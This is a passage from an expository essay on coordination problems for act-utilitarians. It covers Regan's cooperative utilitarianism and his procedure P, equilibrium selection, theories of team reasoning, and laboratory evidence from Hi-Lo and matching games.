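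3*p*² + 4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5*p*².

This reaches its maximum of 3.2 when *p* = 0.8. Both then push 64 per cent of the time, exactly one pushes 32 per cent of the time, and neither pushes 4 per cent of the time.

J. J. C. Smart proposed a solution of this kind in Smart and Williams. He used Richard Brandt's example of a Frenchman living in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to heat their homes to no more than 50°F. Smart accepted that the Frenchman does more good by keeping warm if nearly everyone else will obey and nobody will find out. But if his neighbours are all act-utilitarians too, everyone needs to know what the others will do before deciding. Smart suggested that each person should disobey with a small probability, chosen so that the result is best if everyone uses it. If *m* people would each gain *a* by disobeying, and each disobeys with probability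 *p*, the expected net gain is *mpa* minus the expected damage to the fuel supply. Smart thought that the best *p* would be so close to zero that people might as well obey.

Regan replies that this policy would not give AU PropCOP even if AU required it, because 3.2 is still less than 4. He also denies that AU requires it. If Poof pushes with probability 0.8, the expected value is 3.2 if Whiff pushes and

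0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

if he does not. Whiff then satisfies AU whatever he does. If Poof pushes with any other probability, randomising is wrong. At 0.7, Whiff should certainly push, since pushing is worth 3.3 and not pushing is worth 2.8. At 0.9, he should certainly not push, since not pushing is worth 3.6 and pushing is worth 3.1. So AU never gives Whiff a reason to prefer Smart's policy to every alternative.

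Smart recognised that his act-utilitarians would need a reason to expect each other to use the same probabilities. He appealed to Lewis's theory of convention and to people's ability to coordinate, as when two parachutists lost in enemy country both head for the only bridge on the map. It is reasonable to appeal to such facts about people, but they are again an addition to AU. Regan notes that a convention of randomising would also be weaker than one of keeping agreements. AU usually requires each person to keep their agreements when people generally do so, but it leaves each person free to do almost anything when everyone else randomises as Smart recommends.

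With more people, acting alike can lead to much larger losses. Istrate discusses a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which twenty people may each send in their name, and a sender wins a prize only if nobody else sends theirs. The best shared policy is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that someone wins. If they could pick one sender, the chance would be 100 per cent. Istrate also proves that finding the best shared probabilities is NP-hard even for symmetrical two-player games, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for all large games of this kind.

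### Payoff dominance as an extra principle

Game theorists have run into the same difficulty as Regan. *Common reasoning in games* reports a long-standing view that any acceptable account of how people will play should at least be consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Both of Whiff and Poof's stable patterns meet this requirement. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that conditions of rationality cannot always single out one solution, because a game may have several equilibria. Typical two-player games have an odd number of equilibria, and the original button game has three.

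John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added further principles in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) to get a single answer for each game. One is payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium over another if every player does better in it. By this principle, Whiff and Poof should push. Another is risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. With two players and two acts, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what they would lose by being the only one to depart from it. In the original button game, the product is 10 × 10 = 100 for pushing and 6 × 6 = 36 for not pushing, so risk dominance also favours pushing.

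Payoff dominance and risk dominance can conflict when players have separate interests. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after hares gets 7 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Payoff dominance favours the stag, but risk dominance favours hares, because a hunter loses 2 by switching to hares when the other hunts the stag and 7 by switching to the stag when the other hunts hares. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in such cases. Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995).

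Two act-utilitarian hunters would not face this conflict. They would value a joint stag hunt at 18, two hare hunts at 14 and a mismatch at 7, so both principles would favour the stag. The same holds for any common-payoff game where two agents have two acts each and there are two pure-strategy equilibria of different value. A lone departure from either equilibrium leads to one of the same two mismatches, so agents always have more to lose by leaving the better one.

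Researchers still treat principles for choosing among equilibria as a separate step. *General Social Agents* (2025), for example, uses a slightly modified form of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to get one prediction for each of a large number of games. Among the games with several symmetrical equilibria, the procedure chose a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026.

One can argue that payoff dominance should be part of the definition of rationality. Suppose the correct theory of rationality required Whiff and Poof not to push, and each could work out what it required of the other. Both would follow it and get 6, and both would see that a theory requiring them to push would have given them 10. Since their interests do not conflict, neither would have any reason to prefer the theory they had. It seems absurd that being rational should leave them worse off by their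 own standards. David Gauthier accordingly proposed that where exactly one outcome is both the best equilibrium and the best possible result, it is rational for each person to do their part in it. As *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes, this approach makes a preference for efficient equilibria part of what "rational" means.

The argument is weak because it compares the two theories as if someone were choosing one for both players. Whiff can only decide whether to follow the principle himself, and the payoffs for that decision are the same as in the original table. Following it is worth 10 if Poof follows it too and 0 if he does not, and ignoring it is worth 6 if Poof also ignores it. The argument also assumes that a theory of rationality must always recommend a single pattern of action. But if Whiff and Poof would get 10 by both pushing and 10 by both holding back, no principle based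 only on the payoffs can determine which they should choose, and Gauthier's is not meant to.

Someone who followed payoff dominance without exception would also lose PropAU. If Whiff knows that Poof has fallen asleep at his desk, pushing is worth 0 and not pushing is worth 6, so he should not push his button, even though the best equilibrium is for both to push. A defender can reply that the principle applies only among people who all accept it. With that restriction it never conflicts with AU, since everyone satisfies AU in the best pattern. But Whiff then has to find out whether Poof accepts the principle, and he cannot infer this from the fact that Poof is an act-utilitarian.

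## Regan's cooperative utilitarianism

If a principle applies only among people who accept it, Whiff must find out who those people are. Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism (CU), makes this search a moral requirement. An agent first works out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then does their part in the best plan for that group. Regan wanted a theory that has both PropAU and PropCOP and also does well when only some people satisfy it.

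### Adaptability

Regan calls a theory "adaptable" if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always jointly produce the best results possible given what everyone else does. Such a theory has PropCOP because, when everyone satisfies it, the group includes everyone and has no outsiders' behaviour to take as given. It also has PropAU because the agents who satisfy it jointly produce the best results they can, and every member of a group that does this satisfies AU.

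A theory can apparently have PropAU and PropCOP without being adaptable. Suppose a third person, Biff, also has a button. If all three push, the result is worth 20. If Biff pushes and either of the others does not, it is worth nothing. If Biff does not push, Whiff and Poof face their usual payoffs. Now suppose Biff misreads the instructions and does not push. PropCOP no longer guarantees anything, because Biff has not satisfied the theory. PropAU guarantees only that neither Whiff nor Poof could improve the result by changing only their own choice, so they might both hold back and get 6, whereas an adaptable theory would guarantee them 10.

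### Why a theory about acts alone cannot be adaptable

Most utilitarian theories have the same form. Each picks out one or more of the acts open to an agent in the circumstances, and the agent satisfies the theory if and only if he does one of them. His reasons and his way of deciding do not matter. Regan calls such theories "exclusively act-oriented" and proves that none of them can be adaptable. Let T be a theory of this form that has both PropAU and PropCOP, and apply it to Whiff and Poof's original table:

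1. Suppose Poof does not push. The best Whiff can do is not to push either, since that is worth 6 and pushing is worth 0.
2. T has PropAU, so Whiff cannot satisfy it by pushing.
3. T must pick out at least one act, so it picks out "not push" and nothing else. Whiff therefore satisfies T simply by not pushing.
4. By the same reasoning, Poof satisfies T by not pushing when Whiff does not push.
5. If neither pushes, then, both satisfy T. The result is worth 6 when they could have had 10, so T does not have PropCOP after all.

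At step 3, T must permit Whiff to hold back when Poof does, and because T judges only acts, it cannot require anything more of him.

Giving AU a better decision method would not help. Even if a theory told everyone to use an infallible procedure for finding the act that AU requires, the two agents could both use it correctly and still not push, because AU requires each not to push when the other doesn't push.

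The extra requirement has to be of some other kind, and Regan shows that a trick requirement can make a theory adaptable in Whiff and Poof's case. Each agent must push if the other pushes, and otherwise must hold back while thinking of a larger number than any the other thinks of. They cannot both think of the larger number, so they can both satisfy this theory only by pushing. But the trick works by ensuring that at least one of them fails to satisfy the theory whenever both hold back, and it does not help them reach the 10. Regan wants a requirement that any number of people can satisfy together and that guides them to the better outcome.

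### The five steps

CU directs each agent to cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, in producing the best consequences given what the non-cooperators do. Regan first sketches it in five steps:

1. Be ready to do one's part in the best plan for the cooperators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. Identify the other people who are willing and able to cooperate.
3. Ascertain what everyone else is doing, or how they would respond to the cooperators.
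4. Find the best plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour.
5. Do one's part in the plan.

The table follows Whiff through these steps twice.

| Step | Poof is also willing | Poof is selfish and will not push |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Whiff is ready to cooperate | Whiff is ready to cooperate |
| **2** | He counts Poof as a cooperator | He finds no other cooperator |
| **3** | There is nobody else to consider | He sees that Poof will not push |
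| **4** | The best plan is for both to push | The best plan for Whiff alone is not to push |
| **5** | He pushes, as does Poof, and they get 10 | He does not push, and the result is 6 |

When Poof is selfish, CU reduces to AU, because Whiff is the only member of his group and has to take Poof's behaviour as given. Regan quotes a similar thought from the philosopher Colin Strang, that if a lifeboat needs a crew of two and only one person volunteers, all he can do is hold himself ready.

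Now suppose both are selfish and neither pushes. Both satisfy AU, but neither satisfies CU, because neither was ready to cooperate. The proof therefore doesn't apply to CU. The bad outcome can still happen, but only if someone fails to do what CU requires.

CU also avoids pointless sacrifices. Regan imagines a lawn that a thousand people would each like to cross. Five hundred of them are selfish and will cross whatever the others do, and five hundred crossings do all the damage the lawn can suffer. Someone who asks only what would be best if everyone did it will still walk round the ruined grass, but under CU, the unselfish people should cross it.

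### Why cooperation requires correct beliefs

Whiff and Poof can both push without cooperating. Regan gives several examples:

- Poof is selfish and wrongly thinks that pushing will benefit him.
- Poof means well but has misread the table. He thinks that the best pattern is for him to push while Whiff holds back.
- Poof understands the table but believes that Whiff is selfish, and also confused enough to push by mistake.

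In each example, Poof pushes. If Whiff works this out and pushes too, they get 10, but only because Poof's error happened to lead him to the right button. In the second example, Poof would even disapprove of what Whiff does.

Cooperation therefore depends on what people believe about each other's motives, understanding, and beliefs. This hierarchy of beliefs has no natural end, much like common knowledge, but Regan does not require anyone to hold infinitely many beliefs. The cooperators must have the right motive, understand the basic situation, and know that the others do too. At higher levels, they need only avoid false beliefs. They must also do the right act, since a well-informed Poof might still fail to push because his finger slips.

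Regan acknowledges that this resembles Lewis's account of convention, but he points out that Lewis and Schelling usually assumed everyone in the game was trying to coordinate and understood the problem. A moral agent cannot assume this, because the best plan depends on who is taking part.

### Procedure P

The second of the five steps seems circular. Whiff is a cooperator only if he identifies the cooperators correctly, and the same is true of Poof. So whether Whiff should count Poof as a cooperator depends on whether Poof is right to count Whiff as one, which depends on whether Whiff should count Poof. The economist Roy Harrod had earlier suggested that people should join a useful practice if enough others were moral enough to join it too. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed this as either circular or self-contradictory.

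If each agent could correctly exclude the other from the group of cooperators just because the other excluded him, both could satisfy cooperative utilitarianism by holding back, and the theory would be no better than act-utilitarianism.

Checking each other's reasoning before acting is not enough, because Poof can make his mistake during the check. Suppose Whiff finds no errors and pushes, while Poof wrongly decides that Whiff has made one, excludes him and holds back. The result is 0, although Whiff followed the instructions perfectly. A second check would catch mistakes made in the first, but someone could make a mistake in the second, and so on without end. A single check that also covered itself would bring back the circle.

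Regan solves this with a decision procedure that he calls P. Slightly simplified, it tells each agent to do the following:

1. Begin with everyone else on the list of cooperators.
2. Strike out anyone who will not follow their own reasoning through, for example by reaching a conclusion and then acting on impulse.
3. Ascertain how the people who are off the list will behave.
4. Find the best plan for oneself and the people still on the list.
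5. Check whether anyone on the list has made a mistake so far. If so, strike them out and go back to step 3.
6. Check whether anyone on the list is going back for another round. If so, strike out those who are not, and go back to step 3.
7. Otherwise, do one's part in the plan.

Because everyone starts on the list, each exclusion needs a reason that does not depend on the exclusion itself. At step 5, Whiff may strike Poof off the list only for a mistake that Poof has already made. If neither has made a mistake and they strike each other off in the first round, both have misapplied P, because neither exclusion can justify the other.

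Step 6 deals with mistakes made during the check. Whiff only has to see whether the others are returning to step 3, so he can complete it without first deciding whether they are right to do so. If Poof wrongly strikes Whiff out, Poof has to return to step 3 under P. Whiff sees this, returns as well, and finds Poof's mistake in the next round. He then strikes Poof out, finds out that Poof will not push, and does not push either. The result is 6, the best that Whiff could produce given what Poof does.

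Whiff and Poof both begin with a plan for themselves and Biff to push their buttons, which would be worth 20. At step 5 they discover that Biff has misread the instructions, so they strike him off the list and find out that he will not push. The best plan for the remaining two is still to push, so they do, and get 10.

Regan proves that this works for any number of people. Those who satisfy P always strike out the same people and never strike out each other. They therefore finish with the same list and the same plan, and they act on it together.

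The words "ascertain" and "check" can be misleading, because P requires each agent to have correct beliefs about the others but does not specify their source. The beliefs could come from long acquaintance or a lucky guess. Whiff needs to believe that Poof has reasoned correctly so far and will act on his own conclusion. It follows that Poof will push, so Whiff does not need a separate belief about that.

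### When the checking stops

Suppose Whiff and Poof have struck out everyone else and reach step 6 without a mistake. Each can stop and act, or go through the steps again.

| | Poof stops | Poof goes round again |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff stops** | Both are following P | Neither is following P |
| **Whiff goes round again** | Neither is following P | Both are following P |

Whiff should go round again if Poof does, and stop if Poof stops. P determines what each of them should do given what the other does, but not when the pair should stop. Regan recognises this as the same kind of gap he found in AU.

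This gap is less serious in P, because stopping now and stopping after another round lead to the same plan. The agents cannot keep adding rounds for ever, since nobody can complete an infinite number of steps. Regan thinks any plausible theory will have a gap of this kind if it makes one person's duty depend on what others do.

But if Whiff stops and Poof goes round again, as in the table's mismatches, neither has satisfied P, so Regan's guarantee does not apply to them. The theory remains adaptable because it counts both as having failed. Two people who want to satisfy P still have to match each other's choice about when to stop, and P includes no method for doing so.

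### Ties between equally good plans

The gap is more serious when there are several best plans. In this version of the button case, Whiff and Poof do equally well by both pushing or by both holding back:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 10 |

Agents can know everything about each other's goodwill and understanding and still not know which of the best plans to choose. Regan adds a step to P in which each agent provisionally picks one of the best plans and checks whether the others have picked the same one. If not, they all pick again. Two people picking at random between two plans have a 1/2 chance of agreeing on the first attempt and a 31/32 chance of agreeing within five. But they can only repeat the attempt if each knows what the other picked, and Regan admits that this method is far from practical in most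 cases.

For practical purposes, Regan recommends looking for cues, as Schelling did. Suppose two baseball fans must name the same player from Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax. Regan expects them to choose Koufax, because he is the only pitcher. Koufax stands out only because they are trying to agree, so neither fan needs to think he is the best player or be inclined to name him in other circumstances.

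Where there are no cues, an inferior plan may be the better choice. Suppose each agent has three acts, and the result is worth 2 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. If they aim for a 3, they have an even chance of matching, so they get 1.5 on average. Only one outcome is worth 2, so they can both aim for it and expect to get it.

People can also divide a task by varying their own behaviour. Suppose the best use of a lawn is for people to cross it 100 times a year, and 100 people each have ten chances to cross. If each person crosses once, they reach the best total, and no one has to decide which few people get to cross.

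These suggestions are sensible, but they rely on facts about what people notice and expect. When act-utilitarians argued that pushing was obviously right, Regan refused to let them treat such facts as part of their theory. He does not treat them as part of CU either, and says that people who follow these suggestions may not satisfy CU. For example, those who settle for the 2 have given up trying to produce the best possible result.

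### Objections to the procedure

Hardly anyone could apply P to an ordinary decision. Regan agrees, and says he devised it only to prove that a theory like CU is logically possible. In practice, a cooperator should reasonably estimate who is willing to help and what the others will do, then act on the best plan they can find. In a large group, they need only estimate how many people of each kind will cooperate, not which ones. With Whiff and Poof, this is little more than common sense. Each trusts the other, sees that 10 is the best result, assumes that the other sees it too, and pushes.

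However, the simplified method lacks the guarantee. Someone who uses it may violate CU even if they make no mistake about the table, because CU also requires them to notice other people's mistakes. Regan admits that they are more likely to violate CU than an act-utilitarian with a good rule of thumb is to violate AU.

A related objection is that CU requires beliefs that people often cannot reach. If morality can require only what we are able to do, it seems unfair to require correct beliefs about strangers' reasoning. Regan replies that people are able to hold the required beliefs, even if they cannot tell which beliefs those are. AU has the same difficulty, since it requires the best act even when nobody can tell which act that is.

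Regan himself describes an odd case in which this reply fails. Suppose Poof acts after Whiff and will refuse to cooperate if Whiff believes he is willing, but will become willing if Whiff believes he is not. Whatever Whiff believes about Poof's willingness will be false, so Whiff cannot satisfy CU. Regan considers two responses but does not settle on either. One is to exclude people like Poof from the cooperators, which seems harsh when Poof may end up cooperating. The other is to require people to satisfy CU only where possible, but the theory would then no longer be strictly adaptable.

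The procedure may also have consequences of its own, which the definition of adaptability ignores. If working through it reduced the total by 3 units for each of them, Whiff and Poof would end up with 4 instead of 10, and would have done better to leave their buttons alone without thinking. In Regan's more dramatic example, a "mad telepath" will blow up Macy's, the department store, if he detects Whiff applying CU.

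Requiring only the act that CU would recommend, however the agent arrives at it, might avoid this, but it would be another theory about acts alone. If Whiff and Poof are both selfish and hold back, each does what CU would recommend given the other's selfishness, and they get 6. Whiff could instead apply CU first to the question of how to decide, and so learn not to use it on the buttons, but the telepath could object to that as well.

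Regan concludes that no theory can guarantee the best results in every case once we count the effects of deciding. A theory that judges only acts cannot be adaptable, and a theory that requires anything more could provoke a telepath who objects to it. He still prefers CU, because telepaths are rare and the effort of thinking is usually small compared with what people gain by coordinating. AU's advantage is also smaller in practice than in theory, since act-utilitarians need rules of thumb and a telepath could object to those too.

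### Critics and successors

Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, argues that CU gives individuals less help than it appears to. He believes that AU and CU allow each person exactly the same acts in any situation, though he thinks this would be difficult to prove. If Poof pushes because he is cooperating, both theories allow Whiff only to push, and if Poof selfishly holds back, both allow Whiff only to hold back. The theories differ over which combinations of acts count as everyone satisfying them. According to Sobel, if the theories do allow each person the same acts, CU's success with coordination problems is no reason to prefer it to AU. He allows that CU might appeal to a utilitarian God choosing a law for all His subjects at once.

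Sobel also reports that Raymond Frey doubted whether Regan's proof covers every earlier form of utilitarianism. R. M. Hare's two-level theory may not be exclusively act-oriented, since it also concerns the kind of moral thinking people should use. Sobel answers that Hare's theory has neither PropAU nor PropCOP and was never meant to have them.

In his 1983 review of Regan's book, Earl Conee proposed a simpler way to combine the two properties. As Sobel describes it, Conee's theory imposes the duties of AU on groups as well as on individuals. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has done his duty but the pair has not. The theory thus identifies what went wrong without any procedure for finding cooperators. However, the pair can do its duty only through Whiff and Poof, and neither has failed in a duty of his own.

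Other philosophers have kept the idea that people should do their part in a good plan but have changed the conditions under which it applies. In *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation* (reviewed by Lawlor 2009), Christopher Woodard defines a "pattern-based reason" as one that comes from the good or bad consequences of a larger pattern that an act belongs to. Most accounts, including CU, allow such reasons only when the other people are willing to cooperate. Woodard argues that they can exist even when the others are wholly unwilling. Whiff would then have some reason to push even if Poof were selfish, just because pushing is part of the best pattern, though other reasons might outweigh it.

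Such a reason is difficult to weigh. If Whiff gave it the pattern's full value of 10, it would outweigh the 6 he could secure by not pushing, and he would push alone and produce nothing. Dietz (2023), in *Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster*, argues that reasons based on merely hypothetical patterns can lead to disastrous results when combined with a plausible account of their weight. He finds similar problems with reasons based on patterns that people actually carry out, and proposes a different account of the weight of both.

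Douglas Portmore stays closer to Regan in *Maximalism and Moral Harmony* (2018), accepting a standard he calls moral harmony, which is very like adaptability. He tries to meet it by including among a person's options both acts and the attitudes the person can form in response to reasons. A selfish Whiff who correctly expects Poof to hold back might then perform the best available act and still fall short of what morality requires, because he could have been willing to cooperate.

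### Whether CU explains coordination or assumes it

According to *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short account of the theory on the forum LessWrong, if Whiff and Poof both satisfy CU, they first recognise each other as cooperators, which is the hard part, and then each pushes.

Suppose Whiff and Poof both accept CU and want to follow it, but neither is sure about the other. Let *c* be Whiff's estimate of the probability that Poof will cooperate and count Whiff as a cooperator too. If Poof will otherwise hold back, Whiff should push only if *c* is above 3/8, the same threshold he faced as an act-utilitarian. If each estimates this probability at one quarter for the other, both will hold back, and each will have been right to expect this of the other.

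P implies that both went wrong, because each excluded someone who had made no earlier mistake. Yet their evidence may not have shown them this. Relatedly, Sobel says that followers of CU could form "unfortunately convergent true beliefs about each other" in the same ways that others form fortunate ones, for example by guessing correctly.

CU does improve on AU in one respect. If Whiff knows only that he and Poof will both satisfy AU, he cannot tell whether they will get 10 or 6, whereas if he knows that they will both satisfy CU, he can be certain of 10. But to know that they will both satisfy CU, he must know that Poof is willing to cooperate, understands the table and has identified Whiff as a fellow cooperator. None of this follows from Poof's wanting the best outcome. Regan leaves open how Whiff might learn these things, but mentions past experience of Poof and a general trust in other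 people as possible grounds.

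## Team reasoning and how people coordinate in experiments

The question that Regan leaves open about Whiff also arises for ordinary people. They usually solve problems like the two buttons without effort, but standard game theory cannot explain how. Some economists think that people do this by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", which they call team reasoning.

### From "I" to "we"

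As Bacharach (1999) describes it, an agent who team reasons works out which combination of acts best serves the team's objective, then does her part. Ordinary individual reasoning is the special case in which the team has one member.

Bacharach called a game Hi-Lo if its two players want to match and one match is better for both of them than the other. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes one of his examples, in which two people each click on A or B. They get £100 each if both click on A, £1 each if both click on B, and nothing if they click on different letters. Whiff and Poof's game is also a Hi-Lo game, with 10 and 6 in place of £100 and £1.

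Someone who reasons as an individual should click on A if 100*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the other person clicks on A. This holds whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. But they need a reason to believe that *p* is even that high, and common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality does not provide one.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out team reasoning as an argument with explicit premises. For Whiff, it goes like this:

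1. Whiff and Poof make up a pair.
2. It is common knowledge between them that each identifies with the pair, meaning that each thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that each wants the value of the outcome to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that the outcome is best if both push, and that no other combination is as good.
5. So Whiff should push.

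An act-utilitarian can conclude only that he should push if Poof pushes, but Whiff's new conclusion is unconditional. The premises describe how Poof thinks but not what he will do. Whiff can work that out because Poof can go through the same argument.

Greater concern for each other would not have the same effect. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, imagine players who give their own payoff a weight of λ and the other player's a weight of 1 − λ. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so their weighted average is the same whatever λ is, and altruistic players face the same payoff table as selfish ones.

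In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, a shared goal even creates the problem. In an example of Gold and Sugden's, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and leaves the other with nothing. If both players make the average payoff their goal, they face this table:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | 8 | 5 |
| **One defects** | 5 | 6 |

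Neither player is tempted to defect any more if the other cooperates, but both defecting is still stable, because the total is worse when only one cooperates than when neither does. Bill and Rose avoided this problem when they became act-utilitarians, because the total was better when only one of them gave a cap than when neither did. Sharing a goal therefore removes the conflict between the players here, but leaves them with the same coordination problem as Whiff and Poof.

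Team reasoning solves that problem only for agents who satisfy the second premise, and having the same goal does not guarantee that they do. Whiff and Poof could agree completely about what is good and still each think as an individual. Gold and Sugden claim that the argument is valid, but not that anyone ought to identify with a group. The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to settle which group, if any, a person should act as part of. Gold and Colman doubt that a theory of how to achieve given ends can do this. Judging whether joining a team is worthwhile requires a standard of success, and if every goal is the goal of some agent, that standard already belongs either to the individual or to the team.

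The argument also depends on the fourth premise, because no conclusion follows if two joint plans tie for best. Istrate describes a game with two best plans in which the players get the worst outcome if each follows a different one.

### What Whiff must believe about Poof

Gold and Sugden classify cooperative utilitarianism (CU) as a "restricted" form of team reasoning, because the cooperators know who belongs to the team and take everyone else's behaviour as given. Whiff therefore has to be right about whether Poof is a cooperator.

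In Bacharach's less demanding theory, people come to see a situation as a problem "for us" or "for me" without choosing to, much as they see the ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. He expected Hi-Lo games to prompt the "we" view fairly reliably and Prisoner's Dilemmas to prompt it less reliably, since a player who notices that the other could double-cross her may stop thinking in terms of "we". Whiff needs to know only how likely it is that Poof sees the problem as he does. In Gold and Sugden's presentation, this probability is common knowledge among the people who think as team members.

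Robert Sugden's version requires more assurance. His team reasoner is ready to do her part, but she acts only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and accept the same way of reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this seemingly circular condition to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. Each country can ratify without waiting for the others, because ratifying commits it to nothing until enough others have ratified too. The assurance might come from a public commitment or from experience, as when people notice that strangers in their town generally give directions when asked.

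| Version | What Whiff needs to believe | What he does if he is sure Poof will not take part |
|---|---|---|
| **CU** | Correctly, whether Poof is cooperating | The best he can do given Poof's behaviour |
| **Bacharach** | How likely Poof is to think as a team member | The best he can do for the pair given Poof's behaviour |
| **Sugden** | That Poof identifies with the pair and reasons in the same way | Whatever he would do as an individual |

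If Poof will certainly not push, all three versions lead an act-utilitarian Whiff to hold back. They differ in the caps example. Suppose Bill knows that Rose will keep her cap. If he gives her his, the total rises from 2 to 3, but he loses 1. Under both CU and Bacharach's theory, Bill should hand it over if he cares about the total. Sugden's theory does not require this, because Sugden thinks of team reasoning as a way for everyone involved to benefit.

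Gold and Colman report that Sugden later relaxed his theory in another way. A convention can now count as a solution if it gives each person more than they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. Whiff can guarantee an expected value of at most 3.75, by pushing with probability 3/8. Both holding back is worth 6, which is more, so it can count as a solution, and the later theory no longer requires Whiff and Poof to choose the better outcome.

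### Partners who may not think as a team

Bacharach's theory specifies exactly how reliable a partner has to be. Suppose that Whiff and Poof each think as a team member with probability *w*, independently of each other, and that each leaves his button alone otherwise. They can compare two plans for when they do think as team members.

| Who thinks as a team member | Probability | Value of the plan "push" | Value of the plan "nobody pushes" |
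|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | *w*² | 10 | 6 |
| **Exactly one** | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | 0 | 6 |
| **Neither** | (1 − *w*)² | 6 | 6 |

Compared with nobody pushing, the plan "push" gains 4 units when both think as team members and loses 6 when only one does. It is better when

4*w*² > 6 × 2*w*(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* > 3/4.

(A plan for only one of them to push is never worthwhile, since he would always be pushing alone.)

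Now suppose Whiff decides as an individual, but expects Poof to push if Poof thinks as a team member. Poof then pushes with probability *w*, so Whiff should push once *w* is above his original threshold of 3/8. He should therefore push if *w* is one half, even though the plan "push" is then worth only 4 on average and they would get 6 if nobody pushed.

The thresholds differ partly because an individual cannot change what his partner does. If Whiff holds back, Poof may still push, so holding back is worth only 6(1 − *w*). A team can change what both members do, so it compares pushing with a certain 6. For the 10*w* Whiff expects from pushing to beat that 6, *w* would have to be above 3/5. The team's threshold is higher still because its plan has to cover the occasions when Whiff is not thinking as a team member and Poof pushes alone. When Whiff is deciding, he already knows that this is not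 one of those occasions.

So team members could be stuck with a practice of pushing when *w* is between 3/8 and 3/4. Each would be right to push while the others did, although the results would be better if they all stopped. They can avoid this by doing the calculation, provided they agree about *w*. If Whiff puts it at 0.8 and Poof at 0.7, Whiff will follow the plan "push" and Poof the plan "nobody pushes", and the result will be 0 even though both are reasoning as a team.

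Bacharach used the same idea to explain why people disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden report that typically between 40 and 50 per cent of people cooperate when they play it once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach thought that cooperators see a problem for "us" and defectors see a problem for "me", and that both choose rationally given what they see. The explanation fits the split, but it predicts a particular rate of cooperation only if someone can measure *w* without looking at how people play.

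### Hi-Lo and matching games in the laboratory

Gold and Colman cite Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, as evidence that virtually all players in Hi-Lo choose the option with the higher payoff. This doesn't show that they team reason. In Bacharach's example, a person would click on A if they thought there was even a 2 per cent chance of the other clicking on it, or if they expected the other to toss a coin.

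Experiments in which every match pays the same are more revealing, because the payoffs no longer favour any one answer. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared people who were trying to match a partner with people who could choose whatever they liked. Bardsley and Ule (2017) recount in *Focal Points Revisited* that those who had to name the same whole number as their partner tended to say 1, which was not the most common answer when there was nobody to match. People trying to match were therefore doing more than naming the first number that occurred to them, and were presumably looking for one that a partner with the same task would also pick.

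Bardsley and colleagues found that people will even give up some money to make matching easier. One of their games offered three options worth 10 and one worth 9, and the most common choice was the 9. If both players want a 10 but cannot tell the three apart, they match one time in three and get 3.33 on average. If both choose the only 9, they always match and get 9 each. In another game the options were Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, and people most often chose Ford, the only ordinary make.

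Hodgson's agents could not have used that last method. Ford stands out only to people who know something about cars and can expect a stranger to know it too. Participants also arrive with a common language, understand the instructions in roughly the same way, and have spent their lives coordinating with other people. The experiments therefore show how well people use a shared background, which Lewis appealed to, but not whether agents without one could acquire it.

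### Team reasoning or guessing about the other player

The main rival to team reasoning is cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. A level-0 player chooses at random or picks whichever option stands out to her. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to players at lower levels, and so on. If level-0 players push half the time, a level-1 Whiff pushes, and a level-2 Whiff pushes because he expects Poof to.

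The evidence for these theories is mixed. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Gold and Colman add that in experiments by Bardsley's group and by Andrew Colman and colleagues, level-1 reasoning was the most common kind in the hierarchy, followed by level-2.

In many games the two theories predict the same choice, even when people must first redescribe their options. For example, a player who groups the three 10s as "any 10" will prefer the 9 whether she looks for the best joint plan or responds to a partner who picks one of the two descriptions at random. Bardsley and Ule therefore tested a game in which the predictions differ. Two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each wins that amount; otherwise, each loses the larger of the two. The pair does best if both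 choose 10.

Against a partner who chooses at random, 10 is the worst choice. It wins 10 one time in ten and loses 10 the other nine times, for an average loss of 8. The best replies are 2 and 3, which each lose 5.2 on average.

In the first experiment, 44 people at the University of Amsterdam played this game with another person and also a version in which a computer chose the partner's number at random. The partner still won or lost money in that version, so each decision affected two people in both versions.

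| Choice | With a person choosing freely | With a number chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 64% | 14% |
| **2 or 3** | 7% | 11% |

People clearly did not treat each other as random. They also responded poorly to a computer that did choose at random, most often choosing 1. Choosing 2 was better because it carries the same risk of each possible loss, but a match wins 2 instead of 1.

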